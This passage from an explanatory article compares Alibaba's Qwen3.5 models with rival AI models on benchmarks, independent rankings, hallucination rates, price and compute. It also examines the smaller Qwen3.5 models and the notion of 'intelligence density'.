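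| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in open-source software | 80.0 | 80.9 | 76.2 | 76.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal | 54.0 | 59.3 | 54.2 | 52.5 |

Qwen3.5 beat all three closed models in 5 of the 40 rows, the first five above. It scored below all three in 11 rows and came in between in the other 24. If the four models were equally good, each would come first in about ten rows and last in about ten. Individually, Qwen3.5 beat Gemini 3 Pro in 17 rows, GPT-5.2 in 15 and Opus 4.5 in 13. In the median row, it was about 4.5 points behind the best closed model.

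These counts are only a rough guide because some rows overlap. Four, for instance, are variants of MMLU, a general knowledge exam. Still, Alibaba's own figures suggest that Qwen3.5 was somewhat weaker than its rivals on text.

Programming was one of Qwen3.5's weaker areas. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a bug report from a real project, edits the code, and passes if the project's tests then succeed. Qwen3.5 solved 76.4% of these tasks, level with Gemini 3 Pro but behind Opus 4.5, which solved 80.9%. The newsletter Latent Space noted at the time that Alibaba did not claim to lead in every area, least of all in coding.

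The results for Humanity's Last Exam are more surprising. Qwen3.5 came last of the four models without tools but first with them, gaining 19.6 points while the closed models gained between 8.3 and 12.6. The most likely explanation is that Qwen3.5 stored fewer facts than its rivals but was good at looking them up. Differences between the search tools may account for some of the gain.

The card also includes Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the reasoning version of Alibaba's own closed flagship. Qwen3.5 beat it in 28 rows, tied in three and lost in nine, with well under half as many parameters. Most of the losses were in competition mathematics and programming puzzles. The largest gains were in agent tasks. The score rose from 22.5 to 52.5 on Terminal-Bench 2 and from 18.8 to 38.3 on Tool Decathlon, which tests the use of many software tools. That pattern fits Alibaba's explanation that reinforcement learning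 over many environments produced most of the improvement.

Alibaba Cloud also published a table of scores for the model before post-training, alongside Qwen3-235B-A22B and three large open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Qwen3.5 came first in 17 of the 18 rows and tied for first in the other. Its lead was widest on SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions, where it scored 57.96 and the next best model scored 44.86. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release their models at this stage of training, so a similar comparison with them is not possible.

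### Images and video

Qwen3.5 did much better on images. The second table has 44 rows, 34 of which give scores for all three closed models. Qwen3.5 beat all three in 17 of those 34 and came last in only one, a video test called MMVU.

Qwen3.5 led on mathematics problems with diagrams, scoring 88.6 on MathVision against 86.6 for Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the closed models. It also led on reading documents, with 90.8 on OmniDocBench against 88.5. Most of its leads were similarly small. The exception was V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, where Qwen3.5 scored 95.8 and Gemini 3 Pro 88.0.

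Qwen3.5 was weaker on video, where it beat all three rivals in only one of seven rows. It also trailed the best closed model at operating a computer by looking at the screen, although Alibaba presented this as one of Qwen3.5's main uses. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests tasks in ordinary desktop programs, it scored 62.2, behind Opus 4.5 at 66.3 but well ahead of GPT-5.2 at 38.2.

Qwen3.5 used a code interpreter on two of the image tests, V* and BabyVision, which let it run programs, for example to crop or enlarge a picture. Without the interpreter, its V* score falls to 91.1, still the highest. Its score on BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills, falls from 52.3 to 43.3, behind Gemini 3 Pro's 49.7, which would reduce the 17 wins to 16. Alibaba mentions the interpreter only for its own model. On MathVision, Alibaba's method favoured the other models, because it ran Qwen3.5 with one fixed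 prompt and gave every other model the better of two results.

Independent results on images are scarcer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of AI models, uses MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with pictures. Google's models held the top three places on it on 18 February, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026). Google was also ahead on this test in Alibaba's table, with 81.0 for Gemini 3 Pro and 79.0 for Qwen3.5.

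### How the test set-up changed a score

The BrowseComp result shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model. Anthropic describes the benchmark as a measure of how well a model can locate hard-to-find information online. The model may have to read dozens of web pages to answer one question, and their text soon fills its context window, so some of it must be removed before the search can continue.

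Alibaba tried two ways of making room. In the first, the software removed earlier search results once the retrieved text reached a set length, and Qwen3.5 scored 69.0. In the second, called "discard-all", the software removed all the accumulated results and let the model continue. Qwen3.5 scored 78.6 with this method, which DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had used for their own models.

The change added 9.6 points, more than the 8.6 points that separated the best and worst of the three closed models. It also raised Qwen3.5's lead over Opus 4.5 from 1.2 points to 10.8. Alibaba did not describe how the closed models handled old search results, so neither lead is a clean comparison. Qwen3.5's 78.6 to 74.9 win over Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 is more reliable, because both models used discard-all.

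SWE-bench Verified has a similar problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists scores of 74% for GPT-5.2, 73% for Gemini 3 Pro and 77% for Opus 4.5 in *GPT-5.2*. Alibaba's table lists scores 3 to 6 points higher for all three, so Alibaba was not understating its competitors, at least on this benchmark. But the 4.5-point gap between Qwen3.5 and Opus 4.5 is no larger than the differences that testing methods can produce.

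### The independent rankings

Artificial Analysis published its results in *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026) on 17 February, the day after the model's release. Its main measure, the Intelligence Index, combined ten evaluations of abilities such as coding, scientific reasoning and office work. Qwen3.5 scored 45, third among open-weight models behind GLM-5 with 50 and Kimi K2.5 with 47. That was 16 points more than Qwen3-235B-A22B, the strongest open model of the previous generation.

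Among the closed models in Alibaba's table, GPT-5.2 scored 51 points and Opus 4.5 scored 49, followed by Gemini 3 Pro. By this measure, the gap between Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and these models was modest, and smaller than Qwen's improvement over its earlier model.

Alibaba's individual scores hold up well against the firm's tests. Doubleword, a company that sells access to the model, lists Artificial Analysis' results for four benchmarks that are also in Alibaba's table:

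| Benchmark | Alibaba | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 88.4 | 89 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 28.7 | 28 |
| IFBench | 76.5 | 79 |
| AA-LCR | 68.7 | 66 |

The choice of benchmarks seems to affect the rankings more than any error in the scores. Qwen3.5 beats Kimi K2.5 in 26 of the 38 rows of Alibaba's language table where both have a score, yet Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi higher on its Intelligence Index. One reason is probably that the index includes a test that penalizes wrong guesses, on which Kimi did much better. Alibaba's language table has no similar test.

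The index also includes GDPval-AA, in which models do office tasks such as preparing presentations and analysing data. They can browse the web and run commands on a computer. Each model gets an Elo rating, as in chess, based on how its work compares with that of other models. A model rated D points above another should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their comparisons, so a 150-point lead should mean winning about 70% of them.

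Qwen3.5 had a rating of 1,221, up from 860 for Qwen3-235B-A22B. Figures in Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) put GPT-5.2 at about 1,460, so Qwen3.5 should produce better work than GPT-5.2 about one time in five. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* (2026) rates GLM-5 at 1,412, so it should beat Qwen3.5 about three times in four. Gemini 3 Pro's rating was close to Qwen3.5's. Its successor had 1,316, a gain of "over 100 points", which puts Gemini 3 Pro a little below 1,216.

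Epoch AI tested Qwen3.5-Plus, the hosted version. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)* scores the model 147 and ranks it 13th among the 158 models Epoch was tracking at the time of release. GPT-5.2 has a score of 155, Gemini 3 Pro 153 and Opus 4.5 152. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 each ranked second at release.

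Qwen3.5 was roughly seven to ten months behind the leading closed models. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so being 8 points behind GPT-5.2 amounts to about seven months. In the same data, OpenAI's o3 reached 147 in April 2025, ten months before Qwen3.5. The estimate is rough because each score has a margin of error of a point or two.

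The gap may be wider on long tasks. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending machine business and is scored on how much money it has at the end. Epoch AI lists $1 for Qwen3.5-Plus and $4,432 for GLM-5, although the two have the same ECI score.

### Closed models that Alibaba's table left out

Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5 as Anthropic's best model on 5 February, eleven days before Qwen3.5 came out. It scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, and Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives it an ECI score of 156. On GDPval-AA it scored 1,606. At the two models' GDPval-AA ratings, it should beat Qwen3.5 at office tasks about nine times in ten. Anthropic reported that it outperformed every other model on BrowseComp, one of the five language benchmarks that Qwen3.5 led in Alibaba's table.

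OpenAI also had a newer model, Codex 5.3, which specialised in programming. Artificial Analysis was still testing it when Opus 4.6 took first place, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

Alibaba had only eleven days to run more than 80 benchmarks on the new rival, so the omission is understandable, but it meant that Alibaba was comparing its model with the leading models of December. Two more closed models came out within three days of the launch. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 took first place on GDPval-AA on 17 February, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took first place on the Intelligence Index on 19 February. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* gives Gemini's score as 57, which was 12 points higher than Qwen3.5's.

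### Knowledge and hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it presents a false answer as true. Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 88% for Qwen3.5, though this does not mean that 88% of its answers were false.

The figure comes from a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, developed at Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 difficult questions with short, exact answers, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model has no web search or other tools. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. A second model then sorts the answers into four groups, and the hallucination rate is:

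Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

- i is the number of incorrect answers.
- p is the number of partially correct answers, such as "25" when the right answer is 24.8.
- a is the number of questions the model declined to answer.

The rate covers only the questions that the model did not get fully right. It is the share of those questions that the model answered incorrectly, rather than giving a partial answer or admitting that it did not know.

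Qwen3.5 answered 30% of the questions correctly (about 1,800) and about 62% incorrectly (about 3,700). It gave a partial answer or none to only about 500. Jackson and colleagues also calculate an Omniscience Index, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Qwen3.5 scored −32.

VentureBeat reported the corresponding figures for two of the closed models. The share of wrong answers in this table follows from the other numbers:

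| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 30% | 88% | 62% | −32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 40% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% | 33% | 10 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the same hallucination rate as Qwen3.5, meaning that when it did not answer correctly, it was just as likely to give a wrong answer instead of declining. But Gemini answered many more questions correctly, so it gave about a third fewer wrong answers. Opus 4.5 answered fewer questions correctly than Gemini and declined more often. Qwen3.5 gave fewer correct answers than Opus and declined less often.

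Some other open models did better. Kimi K2.5 had an Omniscience Index of −11 and GLM-5 had −1. GLM-5 also had the lowest hallucination rate of any model the firm had tested, 56 percentage points below that of Zhipu's previous version. Alibaba's rate had barely changed from the 90% of Qwen3-235B-A22B.

Epoch AI's results also suggest that Qwen3.5 lacked factual knowledge. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, Qwen3.5-Plus scored 25%, compared with 37% for GPT-5.2 and 46% for Opus 4.5. An open Alibaba model from July 2025 scored 40% on the same test, which is hard to reconcile with Artificial Analysis' finding that Qwen3.5 had more knowledge than its predecessor.

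These tests make the model look worse than it would in an application with web search, which Qwen3.5-Plus includes. Someone who runs the open model without a search tool, or asks about something the web does not cover, would be more likely to get wrong answers stated with confidence.

### Price and cost

According to Artificial Analysis, Alibaba Cloud charged $0.60 per million input tokens and $3.60 per million output tokens for Qwen3.5 outside China. Both prices were 30% of what Google charged for Gemini 3 Pro.

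The website Noqta reported a much larger difference, giving the price as $0.12 per million tokens, about 18 times cheaper than Gemini 3 Pro. That ratio only makes sense for input tokens, for which Google charged $2. The $0.12 was probably Alibaba's price for short inputs in mainland China.

Price per token is also an incomplete measure of cost, because some models use far more tokens than others to answer the same question. Artificial Analysis records how many output tokens, including reasoning, each model used to complete the Intelligence Index. Multiplying that number by the output price gives a fairer comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6* (2026) gives the token counts for the Claude models and GPT-5.2, and the website Aigazine gives the price of GPT-5.2.

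| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Output tokens used (millions) | Cost of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | $0.60 / $3.60 | 86 | $310 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $2 / $12 | 56 | $672 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $5 / $25 | 29 | $725 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5 / $25 | 58 | $1,450 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 / $14 | 130 | $1,820 |

Opus 4.5 cost about seven times as much per output token as Qwen3.5 but used only a third as many tokens, so its output cost a little over twice as much. Gemini 3 Pro's output cost about the same as Opus 4.5's. GPT-5.2's output, at its highest reasoning setting, cost nearly six times as much as Qwen3.5's.

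Including input tokens, the whole index cost $2,304 to run on GPT-5.2, $2,486 on Opus 4.6 and about $820 on Gemini 3 Pro. GLM-5 cost $547 and scored 5 points more than Qwen3.5, so it was a strong alternative for customers who wanted a cheap model for text, though it could not read images.

The open weights suited organisations that could not send their data to another company and had to run a model on their own machines. Few others would have saved money by doing so, since an eight-GPU server has to be busy most of the time to justify its cost.

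### Whether it matched Gemini 3 Pro

Alibaba's claim about Gemini 3 Pro is the easiest of its claims to check, and it holds up better than the general claim that Qwen3.5 rivals frontier models. Alibaba's two tables give scores for both models in 79 rows, and Qwen3.5 is ahead in 40 of them. It is behind on text and ahead on images. The two models were nearly level on GDPval-AA, which Alibaba did not run.

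The claim does not hold for knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro answered 54% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, compared with 30% for Qwen3.5, and it also led in graduate-level science and in nearly all the general knowledge exams. This advantage probably explains much of its 6-point lead on Epoch AI's index. Gemini 3 Pro was clearly better at answering questions from memory, but a company that wanted a model to read invoices or fill in forms could reasonably have treated the two as equals and chosen the cheaper one.

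When Qwen3.5 launched, it was well behind Opus 4.6, the best closed model on sale, scoring 8 points lower on the Intelligence Index and 9 lower on the ECI. It also wasn't the best open-weight model for text. Its advantage over GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 was that it used about half as many parameters per token.

### Rankings since February

Other open models soon moved further ahead. By 30 April, Kimi K2.6 had reached 54 on the Intelligence Index and DeepSeek V4 Pro 52, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The best closed model, GPT-5.5, had 60.

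Qwen3.5's score on the Artificial Analysis index fell from 45 in February to 34 in August and 18 in September. The model had not changed, but Artificial Analysis replaces the tests in its index with harder ones as models improve, so scores from different versions are not comparable. On the September version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 51, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Qwen3.5 397B A17B*. Running the index cost $7,275 on Opus 5 and $941 on Qwen3.5, whose price per token had not changed since launch.

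In November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first and included two newer Qwen models, but not Qwen3.5. Epoch AI still tracks the hosted version of Qwen3.5, which in late November was tied with seven other models for 83rd place out of 242. The top score had risen to 173, 26 points above Qwen3.5's.

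## The smaller Qwen3.5 models and Elon Musk's praise

Qwen3.5-397B-A17B needs a server with several GPUs, so few individuals could run it. In the two weeks after its release, Alibaba released seven smaller open-weight models that need much less hardware. Three medium models, 27B, 35B-A3B and 122B-A10B, came out on 24 February. The Small series followed on 2 March with 9B, 4B, 2B and 0.8B models. All seven are under the Apache 2.0 licence, accept images as well as text, and have a context window of about 262,000 tokens. Like the flagship, they use Gated DeltaNet in most of their layers to save memory on long texts.

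### Choosing between a dense and a sparse model

The 27B is a dense model, while the 35B-A3B is a mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. Both fit on a well-equipped personal computer, and the choice between them is mostly between quality and speed.

People who run models at home usually compress them first, a step called quantization. A 4-bit version needs roughly a quarter of the memory of the 16-bit original but loses some accuracy. At 4 bits, the 27B takes up at least 13.5 GB and the 35B-A3B at least 17.5 GB.

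The 27B is slightly smaller but much slower. To write each token, the computer has to read 13.5 GB of parameters for the 27B and only about 1.5 GB for the 35B-A3B. If it can read 300 GB per second from memory, the 27B can produce at most 22 tokens a second and the 35B-A3B at most 200. At those speeds, a 5,000-token answer, including the reasoning, would take nearly four minutes with the 27B and 25 seconds with the 35B-A3B. Real speeds are lower because this estimate ignores the computer's other work.

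On a shared server, the difference is smaller. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Reasoning) vs. Qwen3.5 27B (Reasoning)* lists 149 tokens a second for the sparse 35B-A3B and 75 for the dense 27B. A server works on many requests at once, and different requests need different experts, so it fetches much of the 35B-A3B anyway. It also fetches the 27B's parameters only once for the whole group of requests.

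The 27B gives better answers in return. It scored 42 on the Intelligence Index, against 37 for the 35B-A3B, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). In the table that Qwen published with the medium models, the 27B leads in 31 of 37 language rows, usually by two points or less. Its larger leads include reasoning over long documents (66.1 to 58.5) and following exact instructions (76.5 to 70.2). The sparse 35B-A3B was still strong for its speed. *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* reports that it beat GPT-5-mini, a smaller closed model from OpenAI, on 58 of 74 benchmarks.

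The 122B-A10B also scored 42 on the index, but it needs at least 61 GB at 4 bits, more than four times as much as the 27B. It beats the 27B in 23 of the 37 rows of Alibaba's table, including Terminal-Bench 2, where it scored 49.4 to the 27B's 41.6. It suits someone with plenty of memory who wants about the same quality as the 27B at a higher speed.

The 27B model came within 3 points of the 397B flagship on the index. It uses more parameters for each token, 27 billion to the flagship's 17 billion, which helps explain the small gap. The flagship's main advantage is in stored knowledge, which accounts for only part of the index.

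### Memory and devices for the Small series

All four models in the Small series are dense. The specification in Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 9B*, a copy of Alibaba's model card, lists a single ordinary network in each layer. VentureBeat described the models as mixtures of experts, probably because Alibaba's model cards use the same summary for the whole family, which mentions a "sparse Mixture-of-Experts".

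When compressed to 4 bits, the 9B model needs about 6 GB and the 4B about 3 GB, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026). The 2B is 4.57 GB, or 1.27 GB in its smallest compressed form, according to *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). In the table below, the 0.8B figure and most of the devices come from Logdew's blog post *The Qwen3.5 Small Series Shock*.

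| Model | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | about 18 GB | about 6 GB | Faster MacBooks, PCs with a large graphics card |
| 4B | about 8 GB | about 3 GB | Older MacBooks, PCs with a mid-range graphics card |
| 2B | 4.6 GB | 1.3 GB | Ordinary laptops, phones |
| 0.8B | about 1.6 GB | about 0.5 GB | Phones, Raspberry Pi |

These figures cover only the model. The 9B also stores about 33 KB for each token of a conversation, based on the dimensions on its model card. That comes to 1 GB for 32,000 tokens and 8.6 GB for the full context window, which is more than the compressed model takes up. Alibaba advises leaving room for at least 128,000 tokens so that the model can reason properly, which takes about 4 GB. A laptop with 8 GB of memory could therefore load the 9B but would struggle with long problems, and 16 GB is a more realistic minimum. VentureBeat suggested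 loading whole code repositories into a window of a million tokens, which would need 33 GB on top of the model.

The smaller models can run on less powerful hardware. A developer at Hugging Face showed that the Small series could run in a web browser, according to VentureBeat, and another developer ran the models on an M1 MacBook Air, a laptop from 2020.

CnTechPost's *Alibaba's open-source lightweight Qwen models draw Musk's attention* (2026) connected the release to Alibaba's plans for its own AI glasses, earphones and rings. The glasses went on pre-order in China on 2 March, the same day as the release, from 1,997 yuan (about $290). It is unclear whether the glasses run any of the four models themselves or rely on Alibaba's servers.

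### The 9B against gpt-oss-120b

News coverage of the Small series centred on a comparison with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It has 117 billion parameters, 13 times as many as the 9B. Alibaba's table has scores for both models on 22 language benchmarks, here in order of the 9B's lead:

| Benchmark | What it tests | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3.5-9B | Difference |
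|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 50.7 | 63.0 | +12.3 |
| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | 76.2 | 88.2 | +12.0 |
| MultiChallenge | Consistency within a conversation | 45.3 | 54.5 | +9.2 |
| LongBench v2 | Questions about long texts | 48.2 | 55.2 | +7.0 |
| NOVA-63 | Exam questions in several languages | 51.1 | 55.9 | +4.8 |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions in many fields | 54.6 | 58.2 | +3.6 |
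| PolyMATH | Mathematics in several languages | 54.0 | 57.3 | +3.3 |
| MMMLU | General knowledge in several languages | 78.2 | 81.2 | +3.0 |
| IFEval | Following simple instructions | 88.9 | 91.5 | +2.6 |
| MMLU-ProX | General knowledge in 29 languages | 74.5 | 76.3 | +1.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge, harder version | 80.8 | 82.5 | +1.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 80.1 | 81.7 | +1.6 |
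| INCLUDE | Regional knowledge in many languages | 74.0 | 75.6 | +1.6 |
| MMLU-Redux | General knowledge, corrected version | 91.0 | 91.1 | +0.1 |
| MAXIFE | Following instructions in several languages | 83.7 | 83.4 | −0.3 |
| Global PIQA | Everyday common sense | 84.1 | 83.2 | −0.9 |
| WMT24++ | Translation | 74.4 | 72.6 | −1.8 |
| IFBench | Following exact instructions | 69.0 | 64.5 | −4.5 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | Competition mathematics | 90.0 | 83.2 | −6.8 |
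| HMMT, November 2025 | Competition mathematics | 90.0 | 82.9 | −7.1 |
| OJBench | Competition programming | 41.5 | 29.2 | −12.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming problems | 82.7 | 65.6 | −17.1 |

The 9B scored higher on 14 of the 22 tests. Six of those 14 are in Chinese or in several languages, and two more involve long documents. It scored lower on all four tests of competition mathematics and programming, most of them by a wide margin. It would be reasonable to prefer the 9B for summarising reports in Chinese, but not for writing code.

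Some reports made the result sound more one-sided than it was. Wallstreetcn's *Elon Musk praises Qianwen's new model intelligent density* (2026) named IFBench as a test on which the 9B matched or beat the larger model, although the 9B was 4.5 points behind. VentureBeat cited the 9B's 83.2 in competition mathematics as proof that such reasoning no longer needs huge computers, but left out gpt-oss-120b's higher score of 90.0.

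The difference in size between the two models is also smaller than it looks. gpt-oss-120b is a mixture of experts that uses only 5.1 billion parameters for each token, according to Design for Online's *OpenAI*, a page that compares AI models. The 9B therefore does about 1.8 times as much arithmetic per token as the model it is said to outperform, but it needs less memory. gpt-oss-120b needs something like an H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, which Artificial Analysis (2025) noted was enough to hold the whole model.

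### Independent scores

The two models nearly tied on the Intelligence Index. The 9B scored 32, and Design for Online, using Artificial Analysis' data, lists gpt-oss-120b at 33.3. The 4B scored 27, ahead of OpenAI's smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, which scored about 24.

Artificial Analysis also compared the Small series with the Qwen3 models closest in size:

| Qwen3.5 model | Score | Nearest Qwen3 model | Score |
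|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 32 | Qwen3 VL 8B | 17 |
| 4B | 27 | Qwen3 4B 2507 | 18 |
| 2B | 16 | Qwen3 1.7B | 13 (estimate) |
| 0.8B | 9 | Qwen3 0.6B | 6.5 |

The best models under 10B parameters from other developers were Falcon-H1R-7B, which scored 16, and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, which scored 15. Qwen3.5 9B doubled those scores, and Qwen3.5 2B matched Falcon-H1R-7B with less than a third as many parameters.

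Artificial Analysis also came within a point of Alibaba's figures on MMMU-Pro, the test of university questions with pictures. It measured 69.2% for the 9B and 65.4% for the 4B. Ministral 3 8B, a model of similar size from the French company Mistral, scored 46.0%.

Artificial Analysis did not publish separate scores for 4-bit versions. Alibaba had released its own compressed versions of the larger models but not of the small ones, so laptop users depended on versions that other people made, which may perform somewhat worse.

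### What "intelligence density" could mean

Elon Musk replied to a Qwen post on X about the Small series and praised the models' "impressive intelligence density", CnTechPost reported. He did not explain the phrase. Lin reposted the comment and answered "thx elon!", according to Wallstreetcn.

Taken literally, density would be a score divided by the number of parameters. On the Intelligence Index, this gives 3.6 points per billion parameters for the 9B, 6.8 for the 4B, 8 for the 2B, 11 for the 0.8B and 0.1 for the flagship. By this measure, the least capable model in the family ranks highest, and the old Qwen3 0.6B, also at about 11, has about three times the new 9B's ratio. The ratio favors small models because scores rise much more slowly than parameter counts.

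Musk may simply have meant that the models scored unusually well for their size. The comparison with other models under 10B parameters supports that reading, at least for the 9B and 4B models.

Researchers had already proposed a more careful definition. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company ModelBest, define a model's capability density as:

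ρ = N̂ / N

- N is the number of parameters the model has.
- N̂ is its effective size, the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score.

A model with a density of 2 does as well as a reference model twice its size. This measure removes the bias towards tiny models because it compares sizes at equal scores, rather than assuming that doubling the parameters should double the score.

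To find N̂, Xiao and colleagues trained a series of small reference models, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and measured how well they predicted the correct answers to test questions. They fitted the prediction error, L, to the formula

L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

where D is the number of training tokens and a, b, α and β are constants. The error falls with more parameters or more data, but each increase helps less than the last. A second curve converts the error into a test score. Running both steps backwards, with D fixed at one trillion tokens, turns any model's score into an effective size.

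Xiao and colleagues measured the density of 29 open models on five benchmarks and found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. They warned that the rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference models.

The Small series' density can be roughly calculated using Qwen3 as the reference. The 0.8B scored 9, between Qwen3's 0.6B and 1.7B models, which suggests an effective size of about 0.9B and a density of only 1.1. The 2B's density is about 1.4. The 9B outscored Qwen3-235B-A22B, which scored 30 in Artificial Analysis' April figures. The 9B's density is therefore above 26 counting all of that model's parameters, or above 2.4 counting only the 22 billion it uses per token.

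The trend Xiao and colleagues found would predict roughly an eightfold rise in the ten months between Qwen3 and the Small series. The two smallest models fell far short of that, and the 9B may have exceeded it. Score per parameter ranks the models in the reverse order. The comparison is loose because Xiao and colleagues tested models before post-training, while the Intelligence Index tests finished models that can reason at length before they answer.

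### Whether the small models need less compute

The launch slogan was "more intelligence, less compute", which VentureBeat said appealed to developers who wanted an alternative to cloud services. The small models do need much less memory and run on cheaper hardware, but they may not do less computing, because they generate so much text before they answer.

The 9B generated about 260 million output tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, three times the flagship's 86 million. A model's computation is roughly proportional to its active parameters multiplied by the tokens it generates. By this estimate, the 9B did about 1.6 times as much computation as the flagship (9 × 260 = 2,340 versus 17 × 86 = 1,462), yet it scored 13 points lower.

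The same estimate for the rest of the family uses the token counts from Artificial Analysis:

| Model | Intelligence Index | Active parameters (billions) | Output tokens (millions) | Computing, flagship = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 397B-A17B | 45 | 17 | 86 | 1.0 |
| 27B | 42 | 27 | 98 | 1.8 |
| 35B-A3B | 37 | 3 | 100 | 0.2 |
| 9B | 32 | 9 | 260 | 1.6 |
| 4B | 27 | 4 | 240 | 0.7 |
| 2B | 16 | 2 | 390 | 0.5 |
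| 0.8B | 9 | 0.8 | 230 | 0.1 |

The slogan fits the 35B-A3B much better than the 9B. It scored 5 points higher with about an eighth of the compute, though it needs three times the memory.

The estimate leaves out the work of reading prompts and looking back over earlier tokens. Looking back takes more work as answers get longer, so omitting it probably makes the 9B look better than it should. The estimate is also a poor guide to money or electricity, since a laptop and an eight-GPU server use very different amounts of power for the same arithmetic. The index consists of hard problems, and a request to rewrite an email would need fewer tokens. Users can also turn the reasoning off, which Artificial Analysis found cut the 27B's output to 25 million tokens and its score to 37. It gave no such comparison for the 9B.

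Small models do not have to be this wordy. The 27B wrote only slightly more than a flagship with nearly 15 times its total parameters, and Qwen3's small models wrote much less than the small Qwen3.5 models. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly found that larger models solve harder problems, but their answers are not systematically shorter. The most likely explanation is that Alibaba trained the small models to make up for their size with longer reasoning.

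Google's Gemma 4 models, which came out soon afterwards, were more efficient. Gemma 4 31B scored 39 using 39 million tokens. By the same estimate, it needed less than half as much computing as Qwen3.5-27B and scored 3 points lower.

### What longer reasoning could not supply

The small models' main weakness was factual knowledge. On AA-Omniscience, which tests models on difficult factual questions without web search, the 9B answered 14.7% correctly and the 4B 12.8%. Of the questions they did not get right, the 9B hallucinated answers to 82% and the 4B to 80%.

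The flagship had a higher rate, at 88%, but it answered correctly twice as often. The 9B and the 4B each gave a wrong answer to about 70% of all the questions, compared with 62% for the flagship.

Qwen3 4B 2507 had answered 12.7% correctly, almost exactly the same share as its successor, although the overall index score rose from 18 to 27 between the two models.

This matches a broader pattern described in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), which argues that better training can fit more reasoning into the same number of parameters but not more facts. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it has to store the year a particular museum opened, and earlier research puts storage capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Li tested 100 open-weight models on obscure facts and, after allowing for their size, found no significant improvement over time. If knowledge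 had improved as fast as reasoning, newer models would have shown a clear gain.

Capability density therefore depends heavily on what a test measures. The 9B could rival a model 13 times its size at reading a long document, because the document supplied the facts, but it had no comparable way to make up for facts it had never stored. Even the 27B, which matched the index score of GPT-5 at its medium setting, scored far lower on AA-Omniscience, at −42 compared with GPT-5's −10.

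### Early use and later models

Developers' first reactions were enthusiastic but based on little testing. VentureBeat reported that Paul Couvert, who teaches people to use AI, wrote on X that the 4B was "almost as capable" as the previous 80B-A3B model. The results in Alibaba's table are a little less favorable, with the 4B behind that model in 17 of 26 language rows. The 4B was much better than the older model at using tools, scoring 79.9 to 57.4 on a test of customer service tasks.

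Willison tried the 9B, 4B and 2B and found them "notably effective" for their size, though he said he had not yet spent enough time with them. He was struck that the 2B could reason and read images when its file was little more than a gigabyte. He had also heard that the 27B and 35B-A3B were good for programming on Macs with 32 or 64 GB of memory.

Researchers also welcomed Alibaba's release of the small models' base versions, which have not gone through post-training. These are easier to adapt to a special purpose because they have not yet been trained to answer in a particular style.

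Newer models have since overtaken the medium models. Alibaba replaced the 35B-A3B with a Qwen3.6 model of the same size, which Artificial Analysis now recommends instead in *Qwen3.5 35B A3B*. The improvement at 27B was even larger. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B* uses a later and harder version of the index, on which Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 at its highest reasoning setting and 35 with reasoning turned off, while the Qwen3.5 35B-A3B scores 30. It is less clear whether any model of the same size has overtaken the 9B or the 4B.

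## The Lunar New Year campaign for the Qwen app

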